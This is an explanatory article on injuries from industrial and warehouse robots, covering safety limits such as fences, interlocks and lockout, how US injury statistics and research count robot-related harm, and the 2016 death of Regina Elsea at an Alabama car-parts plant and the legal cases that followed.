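# Injuries from industrial and warehouse robots, and what they show about setting limits on autonomous machines

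## How robots are limited at work and how injuries are counted

Industrial robots are programmable machines that move parts, tools and goods in factories and warehouses. They weld car bodies, unload presses, stack boxes and carry shelves, and many are heavy and fast enough to kill a person in their way. For decades employers have run them under bounded autonomy, which means the machine selects its own actions within limits people set on where, how fast, how hard or when it may act. Accident files and injury statistics show where those limits failed. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety, and a research agency, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), investigates some of the deaths. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* reports 41 robot-related deaths in the country from 1992 to 2017.

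### Fixed, mobile and collaborative robots

A fixed industrial robot is an arm on a stationary base, with a gripper, welding gun or other tool at its end and a controller that runs its program. It normally works in a robot cell, a fenced area that people stay out of while the arm runs. One such robot, at a die-casting plant where an operator died in 1984, pulled a casting from a machine, dipped it in a tank to cool and set it in a press. According to the CDC, the US public health agency that includes NIOSH, the cycle had 27 programmed steps and took about a minute.

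Mobile robots carry loads without a driver. An automated guided vehicle (AGV) keeps to set routes or mapped zones. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the agency's manual for its inspectors, also describes robots that find their own way, detect obstacles, and steer around them or stop. Some have an arm, and some run in fleets.

Other robots work among people with no fence between them. Manufacturers often sell these arms as "cobots", but OSHA uses the word "collaborative" for the job, not the arm. A collaborative application is a task designed for people and a running robot to share a space. The job matters because even an arm that lifts only three kilograms can be very dangerous with the wrong tool or workpiece. OSHA describes several ways to make sharing the space safe. Sensors can slow the robot as a person approaches and stop it before contact.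 A worker can steer the arm by hand while holding down a control. Designers can also allow contact but cap the robot's speed and force, using limits from international standards, so that a touch does not injure anyone.

### A machine that completes its cycle

All of these machines are locally optimising, meaning that each is designed to meet one measured goal, such as parts per hour or loads delivered, without accounting for effects outside that measure. The term applies only loosely to a program that steps through a fixed list, but a person in the machine's path is affected in the same way.

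A palletising robot, for example, stacks goods on pallets. Its goal is a full pallet, and it tracks progress with sensors such as a light beam across the conveyor. It waits while the beam is blocked and starts the next step once the beam is clear.

In March 1996 a worker at a soft-drink plant in Mankato, Minnesota, climbed into a computer-operated palletiser to clear a jam at one of its sensors. OSHA's *Employee killed when crushed by pallet lift* records that every gate had a switch to stop the machine, but the opening he used did not. While he worked, the computer began to reset its cycle and the pallet lift came down on him, because nothing in the program stopped the lift when someone was under it. CDC's *Worker Dies After Being Crushed By A Soft Drink Palletizer Lift* adds that the lift jammed against his body and its motor eventually overloaded.

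Similar accidents happened at other plants. OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly* describes a 1987 accident in which a worker straightened a bag of sugar that had been blocking a light beam, and the palletiser started up. In 1990 a forklift operator reached through a home-made gate to pull an empty pallet into place and tripped the electric eye that raises the elevator. The elevator pinned him against the frame, according to OSHA's *Employee Killed When Caught in Palletizer*. In an automated storage system that NIOSH investigated, a worker's foot triggered a light sensor, and a robotic platform weighing about 300 pounds came down to collect a box, although no box was there.

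On these accounts the sensors worked. They registered whether goods were in position, and the machines had no separate measurement for a person.

A mobile robot has the same weakness in a milder form. It is programmed to make a delivery, and a person affects its route only if its sensors register an obstacle. In a collaborative application, designers make the person's presence or the force of a touch an input to the controller. OSHA notes that force-limited robots usually run at much lower speeds and loads than they are physically capable of. If the sensor misses someone or a technician enters the wrong limit, the robot can operate like an ordinary one, with no fence to keep people away from it.

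### Where a limit can live

People can put a limit in a fence, a hardware safety circuit, a software setting, a written rule or a worker's habit.

A fence works without power or programming, but it doesn't protect people where it has gaps. The die-casting robot in the fatal 1984 accident had a safety rail on two sides. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* records that the employer put up a cyclone fence across the gaps only after the operator died.

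People have to enter a cell to clean, adjust and repair, so the fence needs gates, and the gates need interlocks, which are switches wired into a hardware circuit that stop the machine when someone opens a gate or guard. NOAA's *Machine Safeguarding*, a training course from the US ocean and weather agency, adds that putting the guard back should not restart the machine automatically. This rule is sensible because the person who opened the gate may still be inside.

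An emergency stop is a control that halts a machine when pressed, so it protects someone in danger only if a person reaches it in time. NIOSH's *Worker Killed when Caught Inside a Palletizer Hoist Area* (2007) describes a 2004 death at a Massachusetts ice cream factory. A worker heard a colleague shout from inside a palletiser and ran to press the stop button, but the rising hoist had already caught the colleague.

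A safety function is a part of the control system used only to prevent harm, for example by stopping the arm when a scanner detects a person. Engineers grade its reliability by its chance of dangerous failure per hour. The grade, called the performance level, runs from a to e, with e the most reliable. In the method OSHA sets out, the required level depends on how badly the task could injure someone, how often a worker comes within reach, and whether the worker could get out of the way.

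Many safety functions depend on a software setting, such as a maximum speed, a force threshold or a boundary in space. For instance, while a programmer stands near the arm to teach it a task, the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Because settings are easy to adjust when the work changes, they are also easy to get wrong. An inspector can see a hole in a fence, but has to open the configuration on a display to learn that someone has raised a speed limit. OSHA suggests comparing checksums, which are numbers computed from the stored settings, because a different checksum means the settings have changed since the last inspection.

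The most important written rule is lockout/tagout, which requires cutting a machine's power and locking it off before anyone works on it. OSHA made it a federal standard with *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). The rule does not cover minor servicing during normal production if the work is "routine, repetitive, and integral" to production and other measures give effective protection (OSHA, 2019). This exception matters around robots because clearing a jam can look like such a task. But a worker who climbs in through an opening without an interlock has no effective protection, so the exception should not apply.

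An interlock does not replace lockout for real maintenance, as the trade magazine ISHN explained in *OSHA question* (2000). In December 2024, an 18-year-old went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot. A co-worker who did not know anyone was inside then reset it from the control panel, and the 18-year-old was killed, according to an accident summary in SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*. A personal lock on the power supply would have prevented the co-worker from restarting the robot from the panel.

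OSHA's manual calls over-familiarity the most common problem among human errors with robots, because people who know a machine well put themselves in its path. The operator in the 1984 case had 15 years' experience in die casting and had finished a one-week robotics course about a month earlier. Fellow workers had seen him inside the robot's reach while it was running and had warned him about it. OSHA generally prefers to remove or block a hazard with designs and guards rather than rely on procedures and training, which work only while people follow them.

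### How an injury reaches the record

A work injury in the United States can enter several records, and each has its own blind spots.

Most injury counts start with the employer's log, OSHA Form 300. The eCFR's *General recording criteria* requires employers to record an injury if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a job transfer, medical treatment beyond first aid, or loss of consciousness. Some serious diagnoses, such as a broken bone, count regardless. The rule's fixed and fairly broad definition of first aid includes ice packs, massage and ordinary doses of non-prescription painkillers. A sore shoulder that needs only these treatments doesn't go in the log, but one that needs physical therapy does.

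A days-away injury is a recordable injury that keeps the worker off work for at least one day after the day it happened. It also counts if a doctor recommends time off but the worker comes in anyway. A restricted-duty injury is one after which the worker stays on the job but cannot do a routine task, cannot work a full shift, or moves to other work. A worker who still does every routine task, but more slowly, does not count as restricted. OSHA also lets employers leave out some cases of minor muscle or joint discomfort if the worker can still do the whole job and the employer restricts the work only to keep the problem from getting worse. Both rules can keep the early stages of a strain injury out of the injury log.

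Larger workplaces must send OSHA their annual injury and illness totals, and those with 100 or more employees in designated industries must also send the log and the report on each incident. eCFR's *Electronic submission of Employer Identification Number (EIN) and injury and illness records* sets the thresholds. These filings let outsiders compare one warehouse with another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gets national figures by surveying employers, who answer from their logs.

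Employers must also report the worst injuries directly to OSHA. eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* requires them to report a death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission for treatment within 24 hours. OSHA publishes the non-fatal cases as severe injury reports, with a short description of each. Its *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses* counts 9,034 for 2024, including 2,426 with an amputation. The dataset covers only about half of US workers, because it leaves out most employers in states that run their own safety programmes, and OSHA warns that some employers fail to report. Injuries that build up over months, such as tendon damage, will also rarely appear, because a hospital stay is reportable only if it begins within 24 hours of the incident.

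Deaths are counted more thoroughly. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, state agencies gather an average of about four documents per death, such as death certificates, police and coroners' reports, OSHA files and news stories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2017) cautions that the census's totals differ from those of other agencies because it includes deaths in jobs that OSHA does not cover.

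Workers' compensation claims are a separate record of injuries. This insurance, mostly governed by state law, pays for medical care and part of an injured worker's lost wages. Claims can show what treatment cost and how long it lasted, which the log does not, but they leave out people who never file. OSHA says researchers may be unable to combine its severe injury data with compensation records because the data have gaps.

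### Turning cases into a rate

A warehouse with 4,000 workers will log more injuries than one with 40, so comparisons use a rate. The formula in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* is:

rate = (number of cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked by all employees

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers in a year. Hours worked exclude holidays and paid leave. In the Bureau's example, a firm with 7 cases in 400,000 hours has a rate of 7 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 3.5. Three of the seven cases led to days away from work, restricted duty or a transfer, and the rate for those alone is 1.5.

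Injury rates at small sites can change sharply from year to year. Twenty full-time workers put in roughly 40,000 hours a year, so one recordable sprain gives a rate of 5.0 per 100 full-time workers, and a year with no recordable cases gives a rate of zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) puts the 2025 rate for all private industry at 2.3 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers, including 0.8 with days away from work and 0.5 with job restriction or transfer. Warehousing and storage had 4.4 injuries per 100.

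Changes in an injury rate depend partly on which cases it includes. If an employer finds light duties for injured workers who would otherwise have stayed at home, its days-away rate falls while its total rate stays the same. Among couriers and messengers, total cases rose 11.4 percent in 2025, an increase that days-away cases alone would not have shown. The Bureau traces it to restriction and transfer cases, which rose by almost half.

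### Movement and pace

Robots at work harm people in two ways. One is through the machine's movement, as when an arm or vehicle hits someone or a lift comes down on them. This harm is usually sudden, and an investigator can go to the site and look for the limit that failed.

Robots can also injure people by speeding up their work. When robots bring goods to a person at a steady pace, the person's work rate, the number of items handled per hour, can rise to match. The likely injury is a musculoskeletal disorder (MSD), damage to muscles, tendons, nerves or joints from repeated or forceful movement. This can happen without a robot touching anyone, so even a faultless fence doesn't prevent it. Such harm is common across US private industry, with or without robots. Overexertion, repetitive motion and bodily conditions caused the most cases of lost or restricted work in 2023 and 2024, ahead of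 contact incidents, according to J. J. Keller's *Employee injuries, illnesses down 3.1 percent in 2024* (2026), a compliance firm's summary of the Bureau's figures.

A single injury can involve both time pressure and contact with a robot. OSHA's manual lists time pressure as a source of robot hazards because people hurrying to restart a line skip shutdown steps, overlook safety functions and fail to notice where their colleagues are standing. Suppose a worker who is behind on a quota steps into a cell without locking off the power, and the arm hits them. The employer would log one case, and the Bureau, which sorts cases by event, would class it as a contact incident. The quota would be discovered only if an investigator asked about it.

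## What the injury records say about robots

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics assigns each injury case a code for the object that caused the injury, but in the years researchers have studied, no code covered only robots. A surgical robot, for instance, shared a code with many other kinds of medical machinery. NIOSH said in a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2019), an insurance trade publication, that this lack of standard codes makes it hard to know how often robots injure people. Researchers therefore search the short written descriptions in injury records for words such as "robot" and read the matches.

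### Searching for the word "robot"

The figure of 41 US deaths comes from such a search. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched restricted files of the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries for "robot", "cobot", "autonomous", "laser guided", "driverless", "exoskeleton" and a few other terms, then read each description and kept the cases in which a robot had played a part. This test was fairly broad. It would include a worker who fell from a height while servicing a robot, or one whom a robot arm knocked into another machine, but not a case whose description mentioned robots only as part of the dead worker's usual duties.

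No one could have compiled this list by adding up official codes, because the Bureau had put nine of the deaths under product assembly machinery, six under moulding machinery, seven under vehicles and the rest under various other categories.

Layne believes that 41 is an undercount, because some descriptions have little detail and the search left out terms such as "manipulator" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot). The search looked for "palletizer" only in combination with "lifting arm", so it would have missed a death like the one in Mankato in 1996 unless the description also contained another search term.

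NIOSH had earlier published a much higher count, 61 robot-related deaths for 1992–2015, when it opened a robotics research centre (NIOSH, 2017). According to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), these came from the same fatality census. Layne's count covers two more years but is 20 lower, so it must leave out at least 20 of the earlier cases. The announcement gives no method, but most likely the earlier count used a broader definition of "robot" or included search results that Layne rejected after reading them. Carr's NIOSH slides, *Robotics research in other industries* (2023), use 41, so the institute appears to have adopted the lower figure.

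Each record found by a keyword search has to be read, because some aren't robot injuries. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" include a death from April 2023 titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), the largest US study of robot injuries, searched two decades of claims with a longer list of terms, including the ones missing from Layne's, and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers rated each one on a five-point scale from definitely to definitely not robot-related and discussed the uncertain ones. They kept 1,076, or 45 percent.

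### Maintenance and the moments around it

Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 deaths in Layne's count (83 percent). In 32 of the 41 deaths (78 percent), the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. In 24 (58.5 percent), someone was doing maintenance on the robot at the time. Seventeen of those 24 case descriptions include the specific task, and in 12 of them it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Workers are most tempted to skip lockout/tagout during short interruptions like these.

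The share of deaths that occurred during maintenance rose from 42.1 percent in 1992–2004 to 72.7 percent in 2005–2017, but part of this rise may reflect better records. The descriptions give the type of robot in 52.6 percent of the earlier cases and 90.9 percent of the later ones, and the census greatly expanded the space for text from 2011. Some of the earlier workers may well have died during maintenance that nobody wrote down, and Layne treats the shares as lower bounds. The numbers are also small, rising from 8 deaths to 16. The trend is therefore weak evidence that maintenance became more dangerous, or that fences prevented other kinds of deaths but not these.

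Maintenance accounts for a smaller share of accidents in South Korean records. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019, using labour ministry statistics and the national safety agency's investigation reports. Of these, 355 happened in manufacturing. Robots caught or crushed workers in 191 cases (52 percent) and collided with them in 134 (36 percent). Forty-three percent of the accidents happened during maintenance, 46 percent during operation, and the rest during installation or preparation.

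Much of the gap between the two countries may come from different definitions of maintenance. The South Korean accidents classed as "in operation" typically happened when workers removed a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, checked the condition of products, or were dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. Layne counted clearing a jam as maintenance. By that standard the South Korean maintenance share would be above 43 percent, though the published categories don't show by how much. The American figures also cover only deaths.

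Lee and colleagues have weaker evidence on why people were in the robot's way. They attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 to "access to dangerous places or parts", and link this access to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines. The link is plausible, and OSHA's manual makes a similar point about time pressure. But the researchers sorted finished accident reports into an existing scheme of root causes and had no comparison group of uninjured workers, so they could not test whether hurried workers were hurt more often. The label "unsafe behaviour" also leaves out the part played by whoever built or maintained a cell that let a worker walk up to a running robot, even though the worker made a mistake too.

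Some of the paper's numbers also call for caution. It gives 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents, but its data begin in 2009. It also reports that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, without adjusting for how many robots each country uses.

### Severe injuries and the reporting filter

Mobile robots account for a larger share of recent severe injuries than of deaths. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015–2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which caused 66 injuries, most often lost fingers or broken bones in the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. Mobile robots were thus involved in 30 percent of the severe accidents, compared with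 17 percent of the deaths in Layne's data. One possible reason is that Layne's data start in 1992, when workplaces had far fewer mobile robots.

Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. This makes sense given the injuries, because a sensor set up to detect a whole person may miss a hand. They also want designers to focus on preventing finger amputations after contact.

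Finger amputations may, however, make up a smaller share of robot injuries than these reports suggest. The reporting rule covers every amputation but only those fractures that put someone in hospital, so most broken fingers are left out. The South Korean accidents were not selected this way. Hands and fingers were still the most commonly injured part of the body in those accidents, but they made up only 31 percent of cases, while injuries to the head and face made up 24 percent.

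### Ohio's compensation claims

Compensation claims include much milder injuries than OSHA's or the Bureau's lists of serious cases. About 85 percent of the Ohio claims were "medical-only", meaning the worker was off for seven days or fewer and received no payment for lost wages. The median claim cost $532, but the total was $8.3 million, and six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of it. There was one death claim.

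Contact with objects and equipment caused 57.9 percent of the claims. These include 301 cases in which something struck the worker and 144 in which equipment caught or compressed them, but also 165 in which the worker struck against something. Overexertion and bodily reaction caused 20.6 percent, and falls, slips and trips 10.6 percent. At least 202 claims (18.8 percent) involved a robot that had no power at the time. Much of what the study calls robot-related injury is therefore ordinary industrial injury that happened around a robot, such as a back strain from lifting a robot part, which better sensors on the arm would not prevent.

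Of the 158 claims recorded under the service sector, the second-largest source, 114 came from temporary-help agencies, and 98 of those agency workers were doing manufacturing jobs. Counting these 98 under manufacturing raises that sector's share of claims from 75 to 84 percent. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers often lack safety training and familiarity with the workplace. This is a good reason for concern, but the data cannot show that temporary workers face a higher risk than permanent ones, because nobody knows how many of each worked near robots.

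The paper also describes a rise in service-sector claims, from six in 2001 to eight in 2020, as a trend that deserves attention. The rise was not statistically significant by the paper's own test.

### The "collaborative" label

According to the Ohio study, 75.7 percent of the injuries involved robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. The paper's other figures make it hard to believe that robots designed to run among people, the usual meaning of "collaborative," caused most of the injuries.

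The reviewers labelled 815 claims collaborative, but could confirm that the robot was uncaged in only 336 claims of any kind. Even if all 336 were collaborative, 479 of the 815 (59 percent) would have no confirmation that the robot was uncaged. In 590 claims, the descriptions did not show whether there was a cage. In about a third of the claims, the reviewers also could not tell whether the robot had power. Since the descriptions are one to three sentences long, it is surprising that the reviewers could decide whether a claim was collaborative so much more often than whether the robot was caged.

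Many of the claims also predate the new safety standards for collaborative arms, which the paper dates to 2012 and 2016. The claims begin in 2001 and fell over the period, so the earlier years contribute heavily to the total. Collaborative robots were still rare much later. *Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025), a study of Norwegian factories, cites an estimate that they make up 7.5 percent of the industrial robot market.

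The 75.7 percent figure probably measures how often a person had a role in the robot's task. Reviewers could code a robot as "collaborative", "autonomous/automatic" or "undetermined", and they took collaboration to include assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding, which are also common jobs for conventional robots. Welders were the largest occupational group among the injured, and a welder who loads parts for a robot works with it in the everyday sense even when a fence separates them. The figure should therefore not be used as evidence for or against the safety of fenceless robots.

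### Counts without a denominator

Measuring risk requires dividing the number of injuries by exposure, such as hours worked near robots. None of these datasets includes exposure data. Suresh and colleagues say they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers.

In Ohio, robot-related claims fell by 51 percent from 2001 to 2020, and those with eight or more days off work fell by 61 percent. The paper suggests that better safety standards may have helped, but injuries of all kinds were falling too. The US National Safety Council reports that the country's recordable injury rate fell by nearly 70 percent between 1992 and 2021, from 8.9 to 2.7 per 100 workers. The comparison is rough because the national figure covers a longer period and is a rate rather than a number of claims, but the fall in robot claims is not obviously better than the general decline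 in injuries. The pandemic probably also lowered the number of robot claims in Ohio in 2020.

But the number of robots was growing quickly, from about 1.02 million industrial robots worldwide in 2009 to 2.72 million in 2019, according to Carr's *Update on the NIOSH Center for Occupational Robotics Research*. If the number in Ohio grew at anything like this rate, claims per robot fell by much more than half. The deaths Layne counted allow a similar argument. They stayed roughly level while the number of robots grew, with seven in the first six years and then nine, nine, seven and nine in successive five-year periods.

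Even deaths per robot would be an imperfect measure. One arm that jams every hour exposes workers to more danger, if they go in to clear it, than ten arms behind a good fence that nobody enters. Safety researchers would want to know how many times people enter a robot's reach, or how many hours they spend there, but no public dataset records this.

Carr's 2023 slides present the 41 deaths under the heading "Traditional robots have a good safety record". The heading is fair as a description of total deaths, because robots killed between one and two workers a year in a country with more than 5,000 annual work deaths. But the count doesn't support the claim that robots are safe for a technician working inside a cell.

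### Robot adoption and overall injury rates

Economists avoid the problem of classifying robot injuries by counting all injuries, whatever caused them, and checking whether the total changes as robots arrive. The total also reflects the injuries prevented when robots take over dangerous jobs, which accident lists miss.

The best-known US result links robots to fewer injuries. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) used injury rates that OSHA collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year from 2005 to 2011. It combined these with industry figures on robot use to estimate the exposure to robots of each commuting zone (an area where most people both live and work). An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers a year (95 percent confidence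 interval 0.53 to 1.8), and with 1.75 fewer in manufacturing. An earlier version of the paper reported the reductions as roughly 16 percent overall and 28 percent in manufacturing, with no effect in sectors less exposed to robots.

These effects are too large for the accidents on the lists to offset. The injury rate is based on the hours of people still employed, so it does not fall merely because robots have replaced workers, but it can fall if the jobs eliminated were the most dangerous ones, which is part of what advocates of robots promise.

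The design still has weaknesses. The researchers did not know which workplaces had robots, only which areas were likely to have many. OSHA's sample leaned towards larger employers in hazardous industries, left out several states, and ended in 2011. The injury figures came from employers' logs, and workers who fear for their jobs may report fewer injuries. There is some reason to worry about this, because the study also found more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more days of poor mental health in areas with more robots, but it has no direct evidence that reporting fell.

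Umblijs and Østbakken, by contrast, found that sick leave rose after manufacturing firms bought their first industrial robots. They used Norwegian records for 2003–2018 to identify firms that imported robots, and linked those firms to each worker's doctor-certified sick leave. They then compared workers at firms that had just bought their first robot with workers at firms that would not do so for at least another five years. Sick leave in the two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand. Over the four years after the robots arrived, it rose by an average of 1.7 days per worker per year, or about 14 percent.

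Blue-collar workers took about 2.7 more days of sick leave, and workers with routine tasks took nearly five more, while office workers' sick leave did not change significantly. Musculoskeletal diagnoses accounted for a significant part of the rise among blue-collar and routine workers. Sick leave for injuries rose significantly only among engineers and technicians, a group that includes the people who service robots.

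This pattern fits the distinction between harm from a machine's movement and harm from its pace. Maintenance staff go inside the fence, where a robot can hit them. Production workers mostly stay outside it, but the robot may change how fast parts reach them and how repetitive their work is. The researchers offer this explanation cautiously because they had no measure of work rate. In their data, musculoskeletal absences became longer but not more common.

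There are other reasons not to assume that robots add 1.7 days everywhere. The main analysis follows only people who stayed at the same firm throughout, and Norway has generous sick pay and relatively few robots, at 44 per 10,000 manufacturing workers against a European average of 136. Firms that bought robots after 2008 had a smaller increase than earlier buyers, 1.3 days compared with 2.7, which may mean that later machines were safer. Several checks do support the result, though. It held when the researchers excluded firms that had made other big investments at the same time, and it disappeared when they assigned the robots' arrival dates at random.

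The American and Norwegian findings can both be right. Suppose a robot takes over a heavy lifting job that used to injure several people a year, and the workers who remain spend their shifts feeding it parts. The plant's injury rate could fall while those workers take longer absences for sore shoulders and wrists.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In an article for VoxDev, Luo and colleagues link robots to safer workplaces in Chinese cities. China's robot stock rose by 495 percent between 2013 and 2019 while workplace accidents fell by about 82 percent, but many other things changed in those years, so the national totals alone establish little. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* (2026) finds worse health among manufacturing workers in regions with more robots, including a 0.15 percentage-point increase in doctor-diagnosed chronic conditions for each unit of robot penetration.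 According to *Frontiers in Occupational Health and Safety Management*, Yang and colleagues (2022) found no lasting effect on injuries, and a possible increase in developing countries. On balance, robots probably reduce traumatic injuries in manufacturing, but it is much less clear whether they reduce strain.

### Strain that robot statistics miss

Only four of the 1,076 Ohio claims came from transportation, warehousing and utilities, and they cost $3,406 in total. Warehousing's overall injury rate is almost twice the average for private industry, so these few claims are weak evidence that warehouses are among the safest places to work with a robot.

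Part of the explanation is that the biggest warehouse operators are likely to be missing from the data. Ohio's state fund covers about two-thirds of the state's workers, and most very large employers insure themselves. Some warehouse injuries may also be counted among the 58 claims in wholesale and retail trade.

The larger problem is that the search can miss injuries related to robots. For example, a worker who spends each shift taking items from shelves that robots bring might develop a shoulder injury after four months. Whoever fills out the claim form will probably write that the worker was lifting or reaching. Unless someone also writes "robot", no keyword search for that word will find the claim, however carefully three reviewers read the results.

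Some strain injuries do appear in the records. The Ohio study found 222 overexertion claims, a category that covers repetitive or forceful movements while loading and unloading parts at a robot, as well as lifting or pushing the robot's own equipment. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* groups 303 accident reports into seven types, one of which is ergonomic injuries. These are only the cases in which the report linked the injury to a robot, so they don't show how many reports did not make that link.

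The other datasets are even less likely to contain such injuries. Layne's census covers only deaths from traumatic injury. OSHA's severe injury reports rarely include harm that builds up over months. Lee and colleagues left out chronic injuries because the data are hard to obtain and the conditions develop slowly.

Better coding would solve only part of this problem. In 2023 Layne reported that the Bureau was exploring separate codes for robots, and Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. Both changes would make it easier to find cases in which a robot arm crushed a worker. But coders would probably still attribute a strained shoulder to the box the worker lifted. To find out whether robots contributed to such injuries, researchers need to compare injury rates at similar sites with and without robots. They can do this where one company runs both kinds of warehouse,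 as Amazon does.

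## Deaths inside fenced robot cells

More than half of the US robot deaths that Layne counted happened during maintenance, but a short database description rarely explains why someone was within reach of a live machine. A few deaths are documented in much more detail, most fully that of Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at Ajin USA, a car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama. A robot crushed her on 18 June 2016, and she died the next day. A security camera filmed the accident and the hour before it, and two legal cases later made managers' emails and workers' testimony public.

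### Regina Elsea at Ajin USA

A staffing agency had placed Elsea at Ajin, a supplier to Hyundai and Kia, about three months earlier. On her line, robots in a row of cells picked up pieces of dashboard frames and welded them together. Operators often had to go inside to replace worn welding tips and to clean welding dust off the sensors that detect whether a part is in place. They could wipe some sensors from the front of the cell, where a light curtain (a set of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks them) protected the operator. Other sensors were further in, where there was no light curtain to protect the operator. Elsea was trying to clear one of these when the robot hit her.

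Ajin had a written procedure for entering the robot cell, according to the *Decision and Order*, a 2023 ruling by a judge at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations. Operators had to put the robots on hold at a control panel, switch them to manual mode, open the cell's rear gate and hang a personal lock on it. Each person who went in had to add their own lock. An interlock disabled the robots while the gate was open, and the locks kept anyone from closing it. This gives less protection than locking off the power supply, because it depends on the interlock working, but Ajin later admitted that following the procedure would have kept the robots still.

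About 15 minutes before the accident, Elsea walked past a supervisor into a cell without locking the gate. Over the next eight minutes another operator, then Elsea again, then a team leader also entered cells without locking them. The supervisor was working nearby each time and did not intervene. In *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, the U.S. Department of Justice counts at least five such entries in front of supervisors in those 15 minutes.

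Then a machine in one of the cells stopped with a sensor fault. Portside's *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom*, a repost of a 2017 Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reports that bolts often got stuck in this machine. The team called maintenance, but nobody came. After a wait, several employees, including an assembly manager, went in through the front gate. Elsea's supervisor followed them less than a minute later, and she went in about half a minute after him. Nobody had put a lock on the gate. Elsea was standing a foot and a half from her supervisor when a robot arm started up and crushed her against another piece of equipment.

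According to the judge, two of Elsea's superiors were already inside the cell when she entered. Bloomberg instead describes her picking up a tool and going in to clear the fault herself, which makes the accident look like one impatient worker's decision. The judge's account is more reliable on this point because it gives a time on the video for each entry.

What started the arm is less clear. The judge wrote only that it suddenly energised, while Bloomberg implies that something Elsea did to the machine restarted it. That would fit the way such cells work, because a robot that has stopped for a missing sensor signal still has power and may take the next step in its program as soon as someone clears the fault. A restart command from the control panel would have had the same effect. A lock on the open gate would have prevented either kind of restart.

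A co-worker hit the emergency stop, but the robot stayed where it was, with Elsea still pinned. According to Bloomberg, nobody on the line knew how to make it release her. The team leader drove a forklift to the break room to fetch a technician, who came from another part of the plant and did not know either. Accounts differ on whether co-workers or the emergency crew freed her.

### Citations, a guilty plea and an unfinished appeal

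Ajin's managers had known for at least 20 months that employees were skipping lockout. In October 2014 the general manager for human resources emailed other managers that employees were bypassing the procedure and that some managers condoned it. In November 2015 the safety manager called it an ongoing issue that management had not addressed. He warned them again in May 2016, six weeks before Elsea's death, that "compliance is not being strictly enforced".

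An OSHA inspector had walked through the plant that March and seen nobody break the lockout rules. But two operators testified that word of the visit had spread, and one remembered people scrambling to find their protective gear. The security video, filmed on a day when nobody expected an inspector, is much better evidence of how people normally worked.

In December 2016 OSHA issued 23 citations to Ajin, 19 of them for wilful violations, meaning the employer knowingly disregarded the rules or was plainly indifferent to them. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016) also names two staffing agencies that OSHA cited for lockout failures. OSHA proposed penalties of $2,515,737 for Ajin alone.

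In the criminal case that followed, Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020 to a wilful violation that caused an employee's death. A magistrate judge fined it $500,000, the maximum the law allowed, and ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate. The judge also put the company on probation for three years, during which it had to inspect its lockout practice every week and accept an outside auditor. OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020) dates the sentence to 9 November.

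A judge decided the civil case in February 2023. By then Ajin had dropped its challenge to the two groups of violations that concerned Elsea herself. The judge upheld eight more groups, each for one employee's entry on the day of the accident or the day before, and classed them as wilful, with a penalty of $124,709 each. He dismissed four others because the evidence for them was unreliable.

The judge also dismissed the charge that Ajin had not given workers locks. About 22 of the roughly 30 employees OSHA interviewed had said they had none, but Ajin's inventory list showed that some of them had received one. One operator testified that workers sometimes shared locks because of a shortage, and Ajin ordered several hundred after the inspector raised the matter. He ruled only that OSHA had failed to prove that the workers it named had no locks on the day, not that everyone had one. News reports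 from before the ruling that describe the workers as having no locks therefore repeat an allegation that OSHA later failed to prove.

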